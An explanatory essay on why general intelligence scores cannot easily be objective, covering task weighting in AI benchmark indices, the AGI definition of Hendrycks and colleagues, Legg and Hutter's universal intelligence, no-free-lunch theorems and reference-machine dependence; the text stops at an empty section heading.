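# Why general intelligence is hard to measure objectively: task choice, task difficulty and noise

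## What an intelligence score consists of, and the argument that it cannot be objective

A general intelligence score is a single number that summarises how well a person, an animal or a machine performs on many kinds of task. The best-known example is the intelligence quotient, or IQ. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) traces modern testing to the French psychologist Alfred Binet. In 1905 Binet put together 30 short tasks, such as naming parts of the body, counting coins and remembering digits, and compared each child's result with those of other children of the same age. The psychologist William Stern later divided the child's "mental age", as estimated from the test, by the child's real age and multiplied the result by 100. A ten-year-old who performed like a typical twelve-year-old had an IQ of 120. Researchers have since proposed scores for animals and computers, and companies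 now publish league tables that give each AI model a single intelligence score.

Researchers have no agreed definition of intelligence to check these numbers against. For *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter gathered some 70 definitions. They found that many shared features, above all the idea of reaching goals in a wide range of environments, but granted that it is hard to argue that any one definition is objectively correct. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) still found "little consensus on what constitutes intelligence", and objected that researchers rarely examine what their benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks for AI) measure. So a score's meaning has to come from how people build it.

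### The parts of a score

Most such scores are aggregate scores. The designer picks some tasks, gives each a weight, measures performance on each, multiplies performance by weight and adds up the results:

score of a system = sum over all tasks of (weight of the task × performance on the task)

The tasks together with their weights make up the task distribution. Suppose that two systems take three tests, each marked from 0 to 1.

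| Task | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Translation | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Finding a route | 0.3 | 0.8 |

With equal weights, A scores 0.60 and B scores 0.63, so B ranks as more intelligent. Another designer considers arithmetic more central and gives it half the weight and the other two tasks a quarter each. Now A scores 0.675 and B scores 0.60. The ranking is observer-dependent because it changes with a choice made by whoever designs or interprets the test, even though the tested systems stay the same.

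Real scores involve many more choices than this. A current example is the Intelligence Index, a ranking of language models by the testing organisation Artificial Analysis, which publishes its rules in unusual detail. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 of the index combines nine sets of tasks in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), and each category counts for 25%. The weights within a category are less even. In knowledge work, 91 tasks drawn from simulated business projects make up 15% of the whole index, while 657 tasks in automating office software make up 5%, so each business task counts for roughly 22 times as much as each automation task. That difference may be justified, but it depends on someone's judgement about how much each set of tasks should count.

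The score also depends on judgements of difficulty, though less visibly. The index uses only a "hard subset" of 40 of the 70 problems in one science benchmark, which requires some way of telling hard problems from easy ones. The scoring rule matters too. In the automation tasks, a model that breaks a single safety condition gets zero, however much of the job it completed. A designer with other priorities might have deducted a few points. The test conditions also affect the score. The index is mainly in English and in text. In the business projects, a model gets up to 500 turns per task and no internet access, and the same model could well score differently with a different allowance.

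The makers also revise these choices, which changes the scores. VentureBeat reported that version 4.0 dropped three benchmarks that AI companies had long cited in their marketing. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the top score was 50 on the new version, compared with 73 on the old one. The drop came from the change in the test, not from the models becoming less intelligent. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) switched to newer AI models for grading answers, which raised scores slightly and left the rankings largely the same.

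Whether a score is objective depends a good deal on what "objective" means. Artificial Analysis lists "unbiased" among its principles, in the narrow sense that grading should not penalise a model for an answer that correctly follows the instructions. A grader can meet that standard perfectly, but the choice of tasks and weights is still debatable, even when a score is put together carefully.

### Three meanings of "objective"

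In one sense, a claim is objective if it faithfully describes facts that don't depend on anyone's point of view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* begins with this idea, which philosophers sometimes associate with a "view from nowhere". A room may feel hot to one person and cold to another, but its temperature does not depend on how either feels. Intelligence would be objective in this sense if there were a fact about how intelligent a dog is, whether or not anyone ever tested it or had an opinion about it.

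Objectivity can also mean agreement. The philosopher Heather Douglas, in *The Irreducible Complexity of Objectivity* (2013), calls an observation "concordantly" objective when all competent observers concur on it. She distinguishes this from "procedural" objectivity, where fixed rules guarantee the same outcome whoever applies them. Her example is a multiple-choice test, which gets the same mark from every grader once someone has written the answer key. Douglas adds that such a procedure builds values into the rules rather than removing them. Agreement of this sort is also easy to reach. If everyone agreed to weight tasks by their alphabetical order, everyone would compute the same worthless intelligence scores.

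The remaining meaning is invariance, where a result is objective if it stays the same when an arbitrary choice changes. This idea is central to the American philosopher Robert Nozick's account, in which, as The New York Review of Books summarises it, an objective fact is "invariant under certain transformations". The account depends on which transformations count. Everest is higher than K2 whether a surveyor works in feet or in metres, and the choice of unit is arbitrary. But whether Everest is the tallest mountain on Earth depends on where the surveyor measures from. Everest is the tallest from sea level, Mauna Kea in Hawaii is taller when measured from its foot on the ocean floor, and the summit of Chimborazo in Ecuador is the farthest from the centre of the Earth. The choice of starting point is hardly arbitrary, since each gives a measure of something somewhat different.

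Much of the dispute over intelligence scores is about whether switching from one set of weights to another is like measuring height in metres instead of feet, or like measuring it from the ocean floor instead of from sea level. If it is like changing the unit, a ranking that flips when the weights change was never a fact about the systems. If it is like changing the starting point, both rankings may be good answers to different questions that share the name "intelligence".

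From here on, "objective" means invariant in this sense, because anyone can check invariance by changing the choice, recomputing the score and comparing the results. Mind-independence is hard to test directly because, as Douglas points out, nobody yet has a way to find out whether a piece of knowledge is independent of all human knowers. Agreement is too easy to get, as the alphabetical weights show. Invariance also comes in degrees, since a result may hold under a change of grader but not under a change of weights.

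### Reference machines and Kolmogorov complexity

A mathematical property of the tasks themselves might replace people's opinions about which tasks matter. Legg and Hutter call the problem of weighting performance in different areas "fundamental", and it becomes acute when a test is supposed to cover infinitely many tasks, because the tasks cannot all have equal weight. If every task gets the same weight above zero, the weights add up to infinity, and if every task gets zero, there is no score. The designer therefore needs a rule for which tasks count more. Legg and Hutter chose to weight tasks by their simplicity, in a precise sense that comes from the theory of computation.

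The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program (list of instructions to a computer) that produces it. A string of a trillion zeros has very low complexity, because the short instruction "print 0 a trillion times" produces it. An equally long string that begins 111010110000010 and continues as irregularly as a series of coin tosses generally has very high complexity, because a program that produces it has to contain more or less the whole string. Most long strings are irregular in this way, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings.

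The same idea applies to anything a person can write as a string, including a task. A game with ten thousand unrelated rules has a much higher complexity than a game with three rules.

A program's length, though, depends on the language it is written in. The definition therefore has to fix a reference machine, which is a universal computer (one that can run any program) whose language everyone agrees to use for measuring length. The choice matters because an engineer could design a language in which a single symbol means "print that irregular string", and on that machine the irregular string would count as very simple.

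Any universal computer can imitate any other if given a translator, which is a program of fixed length. Switching from one reference machine to another can therefore lengthen the shortest program for a string by at most the length of the translator, which is the same for every string. A translator of a few thousand digits is negligible for a string whose complexity runs to a trillion digits, but for a short string it may be longer than everything else put together. Legg and Hutter consider the difference small for "reasonable" machines, but this leaves open who decides which machines are reasonable.

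Kolmogorov complexity also can't be worked out for every string by any program. If such a program existed, a programmer could use it to write a fairly short program that goes through all strings in order and prints the first one with a complexity above, say, a trillion digits. But because that fairly short program produces the string, the string's complexity can't be above a trillion digits, which is a contradiction. People can find a short program for a string, which puts an upper limit on its complexity, but they can almost never show that no shorter program exists.

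Computer scientists often reason about quantities that no program can compute by imagining an "oracle", a device that returns the right answer to questions no program can settle. The argument that intelligence scores cannot be objective relies on such an oracle.

### The argument of Garrido Merchán and Lumbreras

Two researchers at the Comillas Pontifical University in Madrid, Eduardo C. Garrido Merchán and Sara Lumbreras, in *On the independence between phenomenal consciousness and computational intelligence* (2022), set out to define an objective measure of intelligence and concluded that nobody could carry it out without bias. They restrict themselves to "computational" intelligence, the ability to solve problems that a computer could in principle solve. Their starting point is Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, a score that averages performance over all computable environments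 and gives simpler ones more weight. They then recast it in a more abstract form:

Υ(π) = ∫ δ(μ|π) S(μ) dμ, taken over the set E of all problems

Here π is the person, animal or machine being tested, and μ is a problem. δ(μ|π) is 1 if π solves the problem and 0 if not. S(μ) is the "area" of the problem, a number that is larger for harder problems. The integral sign means adding up over all problems, so the score is the total area of the problems that π solves.

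Suppose three problems have areas of 1, 2 and 5. A system that solves the first two has covered 3 units out of 8. If someone else judges the difficulty differently and assigns areas of 3, 2 and 3, the same system with the same answers has covered 5 out of 8. The score therefore depends on S. Any difficulty function, a rule that gives each task a number for how hard it is, could serve as S. But Garrido Merchán and Lumbreras describe S as "an oracle function" that gives the objective area of each problem. This is a difficulty oracle, a hypothetical source that returns the true, unbiased difficulty of any task.

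The recasting nearly reverses the weighting, since universal intelligence gives more weight to simple environments and this integral gives more weight to hard problems. Garrido Merchán and Lumbreras treat the weights in Legg and Hutter's formula as measures of difficulty, but Legg and Hutter say explicitly that they weight by complexity and not by difficulty. The definition of S is also inconsistent. At one point the area of a problem reflects its difficulty "with respect to a particular agent", and a sentence later it is the objective area that an oracle supplies. If difficulty is relative to the agent, then two agents are scored on different scales, and it is unclear what comparing their totals would mean.

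The strictness of this demand makes more sense given the paper's purpose. Garrido Merchán and Lumbreras want to show that intelligence and consciousness are separate, not to improve intelligence tests. They argue against Bertrand Russell, who inferred from the similarity between other people's behaviour and his own that they have minds like his. They fear that the same reasoning would credit clever machines with consciousness and deny it to people with severe disabilities. They take consciousness to be a property that a being has or lacks whatever anyone thinks, and they want to compare it with a measure of intelligence that is objective in the same sense, independent of anyone's mind. They accept that each system has a true amount of computational intelligence but doubt that anyone can measure it.

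Garrido Merchán and Lumbreras (2023) published a revised version, *Can Computational Intelligence Model Phenomenal Consciousness?*, in the journal *Philosophies* a year later. They no longer say that intelligence and consciousness are "independent", only that computational intelligence cannot model consciousness. They also cut a sentence from the introduction that called intelligence, as psychologists define it, "relative to the observer and its knowledge, culture and beliefs", but later in the paper they still call general human intelligence "subjective and relative to the observer". The integral, the oracle and the reasons for giving up on both are almost word for word the same. Garrido Merchán (2025) continues to argue against machine consciousness in *Machine Consciousness as Pseudoscience*, but the argument about measuring intelligence still rests on three claims.

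1. The set of problems is infinite. Any real test covers a finite part of it, and Garrido Merchán and Lumbreras infer that every entity has a true general intelligence of approximately zero, since it would fail on infinitely many problems. (They also say that the total area of solved problems is infinite. The two statements fit together only if the first is about the share of problems solved and the second about the raw total.) *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) raises a similar worry against the proposal to add up a system's results over all environments: nobody can list every combination of environment and task, so the sum leaves out whatever the system can do in places where nobody has tested it.

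2. An unbiased score needs a difficulty oracle. Nobody has one, and the reason the paper gives is that a problem may be harder for one system than for another, depending on the features of each. Garrido Merchán and Lumbreras extend the objection to a measure adapted from the AI researcher François Chollet, which rewards systems for handling new tasks with little prior knowledge and experience. They add that both measures would remain biased even if an oracle did exist, though they do not explain why.

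3. Tests such as IQ are biased and noisy estimates, and give only a lower bound. The paper borrows the statistician's distinction between a parameter, the true quantity, and an estimator, the procedure that guesses it from data. IQ is a poor estimator on this view. It is biased because it reflects Western culture and leaves out whole areas of ability, and it is noisy because the person taking the test may be nervous, shy or sad, or may not care to score high. Tastes in ability also change: the ancient Greeks prized memory, the Romans rhetoric, and the twentieth century abstract reasoning. Since a test contains only some of the problems that a person can solve, the true figure must be at least as high as the test suggests.

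Garrido Merchán and Lumbreras draw a practical rule from the last claim, that nobody should use such a score to classify one individual as more intelligent than another. The rule follows if the score is only a lower bound. If Anna's intelligence is at least 30 and Ben's is at least 20, we can't tell who is more intelligent, because Ben's true figure might be 90. But the rule also counts against one of the paper's main arguments against Russell, that a collection of present-day AI systems would already have greater computational intelligence than human beings while having no consciousness. That argument ranks machines above people using the same kind of evidence, a list of problems that each side has solved.

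## Choosing the tasks and their weights

Most real scores cover a short list of tasks, and on a short list anyone can work out exactly when the weights decide the ranking. Suppose that system A scores 0.9 on a first task and 0.4 on a second, while system B scores 0.5 and 0.7. If the first task has weight w, the second has weight 1 − w, and the two aggregate scores are:

A: 0.9w + 0.4(1 − w) = 0.4 + 0.5w

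B: 0.5w + 0.7(1 − w) = 0.7 − 0.2w

A leads only if 0.7w > 0.3, so w, the weight on the first task, must exceed 3/7, or about 43%. A wins by 0.65 to 0.60 with equal weights, but B wins by 0.62 to 0.60 if the first task's weight drops to 40%.

The same thing happens with almost any pair of systems. One system dominates another if it does at least as well on every task and better on at least one. Suppose systems A and B get different results on a finite list of tasks, each marked from 0 to 1, and neither dominates the other. Then A does better on at least one task, because otherwise B would dominate, and B does better on at least one for the same reason.

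Let d be A's lead over B on a task where A does better. We can give that task a weight of 1 − ε, where ε is a small positive number, and divide ε among the other tasks so that each has a positive weight. A then gains (1 − ε)d on the first task and loses at most ε on the rest, since no lead is bigger than 1. So A comes first whenever (1 − ε)d > ε, which is true for any small enough ε. Giving most of the weight to a task where B does better puts B first in the same way. But if A dominates B, A comes first under every positive weighting, because it scores higher on at least one task and lower on none.

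This holds for pairs, but with three systems, one may never come first even though neither of the others dominates it. If one specialist scores 0.9 on the first task and 0.1 on the second, and another scores the reverse, the better of the two has a weighted average of at least 0.5 under any weighting. An all-rounder that scores 0.4 on both tasks therefore never comes first.

The proof also doesn't show how uneven the weights have to be. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) lists the results of several AI models from late 2025 on 17 benchmarks. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, loosely means AI with the full range of human mental abilities.) With equal weights, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 averages 58.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 averages 56.5, and GPT-5.1 is ahead on 13 of the 17. But on a test of understanding computer screens, Claude scores 36.2 and GPT-5.1 scores 3.5.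 Counting that test twice puts Claude first, by 55.4 to 55.2.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro beats GPT-5.1 on every benchmark in the same list except one coding test, where it scores 76.2 against 76.3. Some weighting must therefore put GPT-5.1 first, but if the other 16 benchmarks share the remaining weight equally, the coding test has to carry more than 99% of the total. Strictly, both this ranking and the earlier one depend on the observer, but only the earlier ranking would change for an observer with sensible priorities.

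The top models often have close scores. In early September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5.1 first and GPT-6 Astra second in version 4.2 of its Intelligence Index. Version 4.3, released days later, used a harder edition of one coding test and replaced a banking test with one on office automation. The two models then tied at 53. Astra did better on both new tests, and Fable did better on a set of long business projects and on scientific coding, so a small change in the weights could put either model first. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark that scores models in seven cognitive categories, also shows that models with similar overall scores have visibly different profiles.

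### Ten domains with equal weight

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the most elaborate recent attempt to avoid leaving the choice of tasks to the designer. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the range and level of its mental abilities. Its ten domains, each weighted at 10%, come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human abilities that psychologists built from a century of statistical work on test results.

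Reynolds (2025) argues in *From Checklists to Clusters* that equal weighting isn't neutral, because it amounts to a strong claim that all abilities matter equally. Reynolds would give more weight to the abilities that correlate most strongly with general ability in human test results, with some adjustment for which abilities others depend on. The paper includes a set of illustrative weights, which the table shows next to the published results in points out of 10.

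| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Reynolds's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 13% |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 12% |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 13% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 14% |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 12% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 7% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | 7% |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | 8% |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | 8% |
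| Speed | 3 | 3 | 6% |
| **Total, equal weights** | **27** | **57** | |
| **Total, Reynolds's weights** | **29.8** | **63.9** | |

The new weights raise GPT-5's score by about seven points and GPT-4's by about three. No choice of weights could put GPT-4 ahead on this list, because GPT-5 scores higher in seven domains and the same in the other three. But the weights could move GPT-5's own score almost anywhere between 0 and 100. Putting nearly all the weight on mathematics would bring it close to 100, and putting nearly all of it on long-term memory storage would bring it close to 0. The statement in AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* that GPT-5 is "roughly halfway to AGI" therefore depends on the weights.

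Reynolds's weights also fit oddly with the paper's own argument. Reynolds's main objection to equal weighting is that a system that can't store new memories can still get a high score. But the illustrative weights cut memory storage from 10% to 7%, which is one reason GPT-5's score goes up. If the weights instead followed the objection, with storage raised to 20% and the others reduced in proportion, GPT-5 would fall to about 51 and GPT-4 to 24. Reynolds does recommend also publishing the equal-weight score and the range of results that different assumptions produce.

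The effect of weighting domains equally depends on how the designer divides them. As Reynolds points out, Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory treats the storage and retrieval of long-term memories as a single ability, but Hendrycks and colleagues split it in two. If they had kept it whole, scored it as the average of its two halves and given the resulting nine domains equal weight, GPT-5 would have scored about 61. The same problem comes up inside each domain. GPT-5's 6 out of 10 for auditory processing comes from five unequally weighted subtests, with speech recognition counting the most. Fourati calculates that the result drops from 60% to 33% if the five count equally.

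A designer also doesn't have to add up weighted results. Adding lets a strength make up for any weakness, and Fourati argues that a general intelligence shouldn't be able to make up for a missing faculty this way. The alternative is a family of averages that penalize unevenness to increasing degrees. GPT-5's ordinary average is 58 in Fourati's figures, which differ slightly from the published 57. Its geometric average, the tenth root of the product of its ten results, is 16, and its harmonic average, which penalizes unevenness even more, is roughly 0. Fourati's own measure averages over the whole family and gives 24 for GPT-5 and 7 for GPT-4. Averages of this kind can rank an all-rounder first when no set of weights could. The system with 0.4 on both tasks has a geometric average of 0.4, while each specialist has 0.3.

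The stricter rules also involve an arbitrary choice. The geometric average of any list that contains a zero is zero. GPT-5 scores 16 because Fourati replaces its zero for memory storage with a tiny constant, and a constant a thousand times smaller would have given about 8. But none of these rules gives a higher score for a worse result, so none puts GPT-4 ahead of GPT-5.

Because the ten domains come from earlier psychological theory, nobody can quietly narrow the list after seeing where a favoured system does badly, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out. The same paper distinguishes the origin of the list from the later decisions about adapting the tests to machines and weighting them, which people made with AI in mind. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their weights are one of many possible configurations, warn that the total could mislead, and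 recommend reporting the whole profile.

### Whether an infinite set of tasks makes every score zero

A finite list of tasks always leaves some out. Fix (2021) argues in *Why ‘General Intelligence’ Doesn’t Exist* that no measure of general intelligence can be complete, because someone can always invent another task. Garrido Merchán and Lumbreras go further and infer that every true score is about zero.

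The inference works only if all problems count equally. A system that solves 1,000 out of N equally weighted problems scores 1,000/N, which shrinks towards zero as N grows, but N is always finite. A countably infinite set (one whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without end) has no uniform probability distribution, because infinitely many equal weights can't add up to 1.

A designer could try to get around this by taking the share of the first N problems that a system solves, and using the limit of that share as N grows. A system that solves every second problem then scores one half, although it fails on infinitely many. The score also depends on the order of the list. Rearranging the same problems so that two solved ones come before each unsolved one raises the system's score to two thirds.

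Unequal weights avoid the difficulty. Let the first task have a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on, so that the weights add up to 1. A system that solves only the first two tasks scores 0.75, even though it fails infinitely many others. If those two tasks had been eleventh and twelfth on the list, the same system would have scored less than 0.001. A system can therefore score high or low on an infinite set of tasks, depending on the weights.

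With these weights, the first ten tasks account for 99.9% of the score. *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2008) notes that, similarly, a finite number of environments determines all but an arbitrarily small part of an agent's universal intelligence score. This weakens Fix's objection a good deal. Once the weights are set, a finite test can approximate the score over the infinite set as closely as anyone likes, and a newly invented task can't move the score by more than its weight.

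The formula in the 2022 paper doesn't produce zero either, since a failure doesn't change the solved area. The zero also can't be a share of the total area, because Garrido Merchán and Lumbreras call the solved area infinite, and infinity divided by infinity has no definite value.

The paper also describes the set of problems first as countably infinite and later as "not-numerable". If the second phrase means uncountable, the difference matters, because a uniform probability can exist over some uncountable sets, such as the points on a line one metre long, but not over a countably infinite set. On that line, any countable collection of points, even an infinite one, has probability zero. But the problems that someone can write down as finite strings of symbols form a countable set, which includes every problem a person could type into a computer.

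Fix argues more convincingly that the number of tasks affects how much people differ in measured intelligence. A computer needed roughly 10,000 times as much computing power to beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov as to beat the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. If the test also included Go, bridge and cooking, Kasparov's lead would shrink. Fix simulates a population whose skills at different tasks are unrelated, and finds that differences in average performance almost vanish as the test grows from one task to thousands, although the people stay the same. As Fix grants, people who are good at one task tend to be good at others, so real differences would shrink less. Still, whether one person measures as twice as intelligent as another depends on how many tasks the test contains, even if the two people's ranking doesn't.

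### The no-free-lunch result

Even if some tasks have to count more than others, a cautious designer might want to treat all possible worlds as evenly as the mathematics allows. David Wolpert and William Macready proved the best-known of the "no free lunch" theorems about this case, which is that all methods of searching for a best solution do equally well on average over every possible problem. *The Futility of Bias-Free Learning and Search* (Montañez, Hayase and colleagues, 2019) recounts their result.

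In a simple guessing game, the world is a string of three symbols, each 0 or 1. A player sees the first two and guesses the third. For every string on which the guess is right, there is another with the same first two symbols on which it is wrong. So every strategy, including always guessing 0, is right on exactly half of the eight possible strings.

Hibbard proved a version of this for intelligence scores. An environment in this model is a machine with a finite number of states. At each step the agent chooses an action, and the machine moves to another state, shows the agent something and gives it a reward from a fixed set of numbers between 0 and 1. A table with one row for each combination of state and action can describe the whole machine. All machines with the same number of states have equal weight. The agent's score in one environment is a weighted sum of its rewards over a limited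 number of steps, and its intelligence is the weighted average of those scores over all environments. Hibbard also requires that a machine never return to a state it has already been in.

The proof works by pairing machines whose tables differ in only one row. For example, pressing the left button in state 7 might give a reward of 0 in one machine and 1 in the other. Until the agent presses left in state 7, it has seen the same things in both machines, so it is equally likely to get there in both. The reward may change its later behaviour, but the same pairing applies to every later row. Over all machines, each possible reward therefore occurs equally often at every step, whatever the agent does, so every agent's score is the average of the possible rewards. If the rewards are 0 and 1, an excellent planner and a system that always presses the same button both score 0.5.

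The pairing works only if no state repeats, because an agent that returns to a state can use what it learned there to do better. Suppose a machine has one state, two buttons and two turns, and each button always gives a reward of 0 or always gives a reward of 1. There are four such machines. An agent that presses left first, then presses left again if it got a 1 and right if it got a 0, averages 0.5 in the first turn and 0.75 in the second. An agent that always presses left averages 0.5 in both.

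Hibbard defends the condition as realistic, because the second law of thermodynamics means that the universe as a whole never returns to an earlier state. People learn anyway, because new situations resemble old ones. The equal weighting of all tables removes that resemblance, since what an agent finds out about one state tells it nothing about the next. Hibbard draws this conclusion too: the weighting describes a world in which the past gives no information about the future, and a useful measure has to favour environments in which agents can predict what comes next. (Legg and Hutter's weighting by simplicity is one way of favouring orderly environments.)

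So the theorem is weak evidence against general intelligence. It shows that differences between agents cancel out when the world has no pattern to learn, as we would expect. It does count against weighting every possible world equally to get an unbiased score, because equal weighting is itself a strong assumption about the world and gives every agent the same score. Montañez and colleagues report a similar reply from James McDermott, that no-free-lunch results require a complete set of problems, closed under every reshuffling, while people design algorithms for the particular problems they meet.

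Another common reply is that an intelligent system needs to do well only in most environments. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a post on an internet forum, dismisses the theorems on this ground. But "most" of an infinite set has no clear meaning until someone chooses weights, so the reply already assumes a choice of weights. The post also suggests that humans would score very low on a scale covering all environments, because they would be hopeless at predicting a complicated computer program picked at random. A commenter answers that nothing with limited computing power could predict such programs. If so, these environments do little to distinguish a person from a worm.

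### Weighting by human relevance

Hibbard proposes basing the weights on the world people live in, because people learned what intelligence is by using their minds there. On this view, how good a measure is depends on how its weights abstract from that world. Hibbard suggests writing the environments in an ordinary programming language that works with numbers, so that small changes in an agent's actions mostly lead to small changes in the outcome, as when someone turns a steering wheel.

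A designer can go further and weight tasks by how much they matter to people. This excludes the patternless environments that make every agent equal, and other people can check the weights against facts, such as how many hours people spend on each kind of work. It also suits the reasons most people look at a score. Artificial Analysis cites closeness to real-world use as a reason for recently changing its tests, which makes sense because businesses consult its index when choosing a model.

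One objection to weighting tasks by the working hours people spend on them is that the score then measures usefulness to humans. Suppose calculators take over long division. Its weight falls to nearly zero, and a clerk who is superb at it gets a lower intelligence score even though the clerk's abilities haven't changed. Hendrycks and colleagues refuse to define AGI by economic value for a related reason. OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly considered counting an AI as AGI if it could generate $100 billion in profit, but the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent.

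Hendrycks and colleagues weight by human relevance in a different sense. They ask which abilities make up a human mind, whether or not anyone would pay for them. The two standards can give different results for the same system. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it scored six points higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the overall index but did worse on a benchmark of economically valuable tasks from 44 occupations. A test designer who cared only about those tasks would conclude that the newer model was less intelligent.

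The result also depends on which humans the AI is compared with. Hendrycks and colleagues chose a well-educated adult. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* describes a Google DeepMind scheme that compares AI with people skilled at each task, and calls a system "competent" if it beats half of them and "expert" if it beats 90%. Todd remarks that employers fill most jobs with specialists, not people picked at random. That is a reason to prefer the tougher comparison if the question is about jobs, but much less of one if the question is about minds.

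How much the objection matters depends on what the score is for. An employer who wants help with the accounts can accept the objection, because the employer wants to measure usefulness. It is a problem for Garrido Merchán and Lumbreras, who need a quantity that would stay the same if human interests changed or if there were no humans.

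## Weighting tasks by simplicity, and the choice of reference machine

Legg and Hutter were looking for a quantity of this kind. They wanted to put people, dogs, flies and computer programs on a single scale without favouring the skills that one culture or species happens to value. They chose computation as the basis for their weights, because all the general models of computation that researchers have proposed so far can solve exactly the same problems. The result is universal intelligence:

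Υ(π) = sum over all environments μ in E of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π)

Here π is the agent being tested, E is the set of environments, K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of environment μ, and V(μ, π) is the agent's expected reward in μ.

### Environments, rewards and Occam's razor

In Legg and Hutter's model, as in Hibbard's, an agent and an environment take turns, and the agent collects rewards. In one of their examples, someone tosses two 50-cent coins while a player guesses how many heads will come up. A player who guesses right keeps both coins. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is a dollar or nothing. With fair coins, the best policy (a rule for what an agent does in every situation) is to guess one head every time. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent player notices after some rounds and changes the guess. Legg and Hutter think that nearly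 any game, puzzle or practical problem fits this format.

The set E contains every environment that a computer could simulate, including those that involve chance, provided that the total reward never exceeds 1. Without a limit, the rewards in an endless game could add up to infinity. The usual way to prevent this is to discount later rewards at a fixed rate, but someone has to choose that rate. With a discount factor of 0.95 per step, an agent has little reason to plan more than about 20 steps ahead, which is too short for some tasks.

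The weight 2^(−K) halves with every extra bit (binary digit) in the shortest program for the environment. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program about one millionth.

Legg and Hutter justify these weights with Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits what they have seen. An intelligence test might ask for the number after 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four values of k, and then gives 58. The test taker chooses 10 because doubling k is simpler. An agent in an unknown environment constantly faces the same problem, because many hypotheses fit its experience so far. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight so that agents that apply the razor do better on average.

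It has to be on average, because the razor sometimes fails. In another of their examples, a man lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?". He hands over the note after a yes and pockets it after a no. Any sensible player is saying yes by the 13th note, but the man will shoot a player who says yes to that one. A player who missed the pattern might survive. Following the razor is still more intelligent, given what the player knows.

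Hibbard doubts that Occam's razor applies here, because it is a reason to prefer short answers, and in this formula the programs are the questions. Longer programs are arguably harder questions and deserve more weight. But Hibbard also recognizes that the weights can't keep growing with program length, because over an infinite set they must eventually shrink towards zero.

In simple cases, the formula ranks agents plausibly. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, gets a very low score because it can only play chess, which is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. A basic learner that keeps statistics on which actions have led to reward scores higher. Versions that remember more of the past or plan a step further ahead score higher still.

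### Why the score cannot exceed 1

Garrido Merchán and Lumbreras reproduce the formula and infer from the infinite number of environments that an agent's intelligence "is not upper bounded". This is a mistake. On the kind of reference machine that Legg and Hutter use, no program is the beginning of another program. Suppose someone tosses a coin and writes down 1 for heads and 0 for tails until the digits spell out a complete program. Any particular 10-bit program comes up with a probability of 2^(−10), and in general a program of length L comes up with a probability of 2^(−L). At most one program can come up in each run, so all these probabilities together add up to at most 1. (Mathematicians know this as Kraft's inequality.)

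Each environment's weight is the probability of its shortest program, so the weights also add up to at most 1. The total reward in each environment is at most 1, so the weighted sum of rewards can't exceed 1, however many environments there are.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) narrows this down for a slightly different version of the score, which discounts later rewards. One computable environment is "heaven", where every agent gets the full reward whatever it does, and another is "hell", where every agent always gets nothing. Both have some weight, so every score lies strictly between 0 and 1. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter defined, gets the highest score, though no computer can run it exactly. At every step, it takes the action with the highest expected future reward, calculated with the same weights as the test.

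### What a change of machine does to the weights

All of this assumes a fixed reference machine. By the invariance theorem, switching machines changes K by at most a constant c, the length of the longer of the two translators between them. Because K is in the exponent, adding to it multiplies the weight. If c is 10 bits, little more than one typed character, an environment's weight can change by a factor of up to 2^10, or 1,024. If one weight rises while another falls, the ratio between them can change by a factor of up to 4^10, or about a million. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) derives the same factor of 4^c for weights rescaled to add up to 1, and warns that such constants may be large. With a translator of 1,000 bits, a single weight could change by a factor of up to 2^1000, a number with 302 digits.

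Much smaller shifts can reverse a ranking. Suppose one environment has a complexity of 10 bits and another has 15, so the first weighs 32 times as much. System A scores 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second, and system B does the reverse. A's weighted total from these two environments is about seven times B's. On a machine that swaps the two complexities, a change of only 5 bits each, B's total is about seven times A's.

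The theorem is much more useful for prediction than for scoring intelligence. If someone uses these weights to predict the digits of a sequence that follows a computable rule, the number of mistakes has a limit, and switching to another reference machine raises that limit only by a constant, so the choice of machine no longer matters after enough digits. An intelligence score is a single weighted sum, with no later data to correct the weights.

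According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), mathematicians in this field usually deal with the problem by proving only theorems that hold for every universal machine. Hardly any comparison of intelligence would meet that standard, since no policy dominates another across all computable environments, as Leike and Hutter also prove.

Legg and Hutter acknowledged part of the difficulty, which is that the relative intelligence of two agents can change with the reference machine. But a few paragraphs later they described their measure as objective because, they said, it "does not depend on any subjective criteria". Eight years later, Hutter and Leike called the measure "entirely subjective".

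### A machine built around chess

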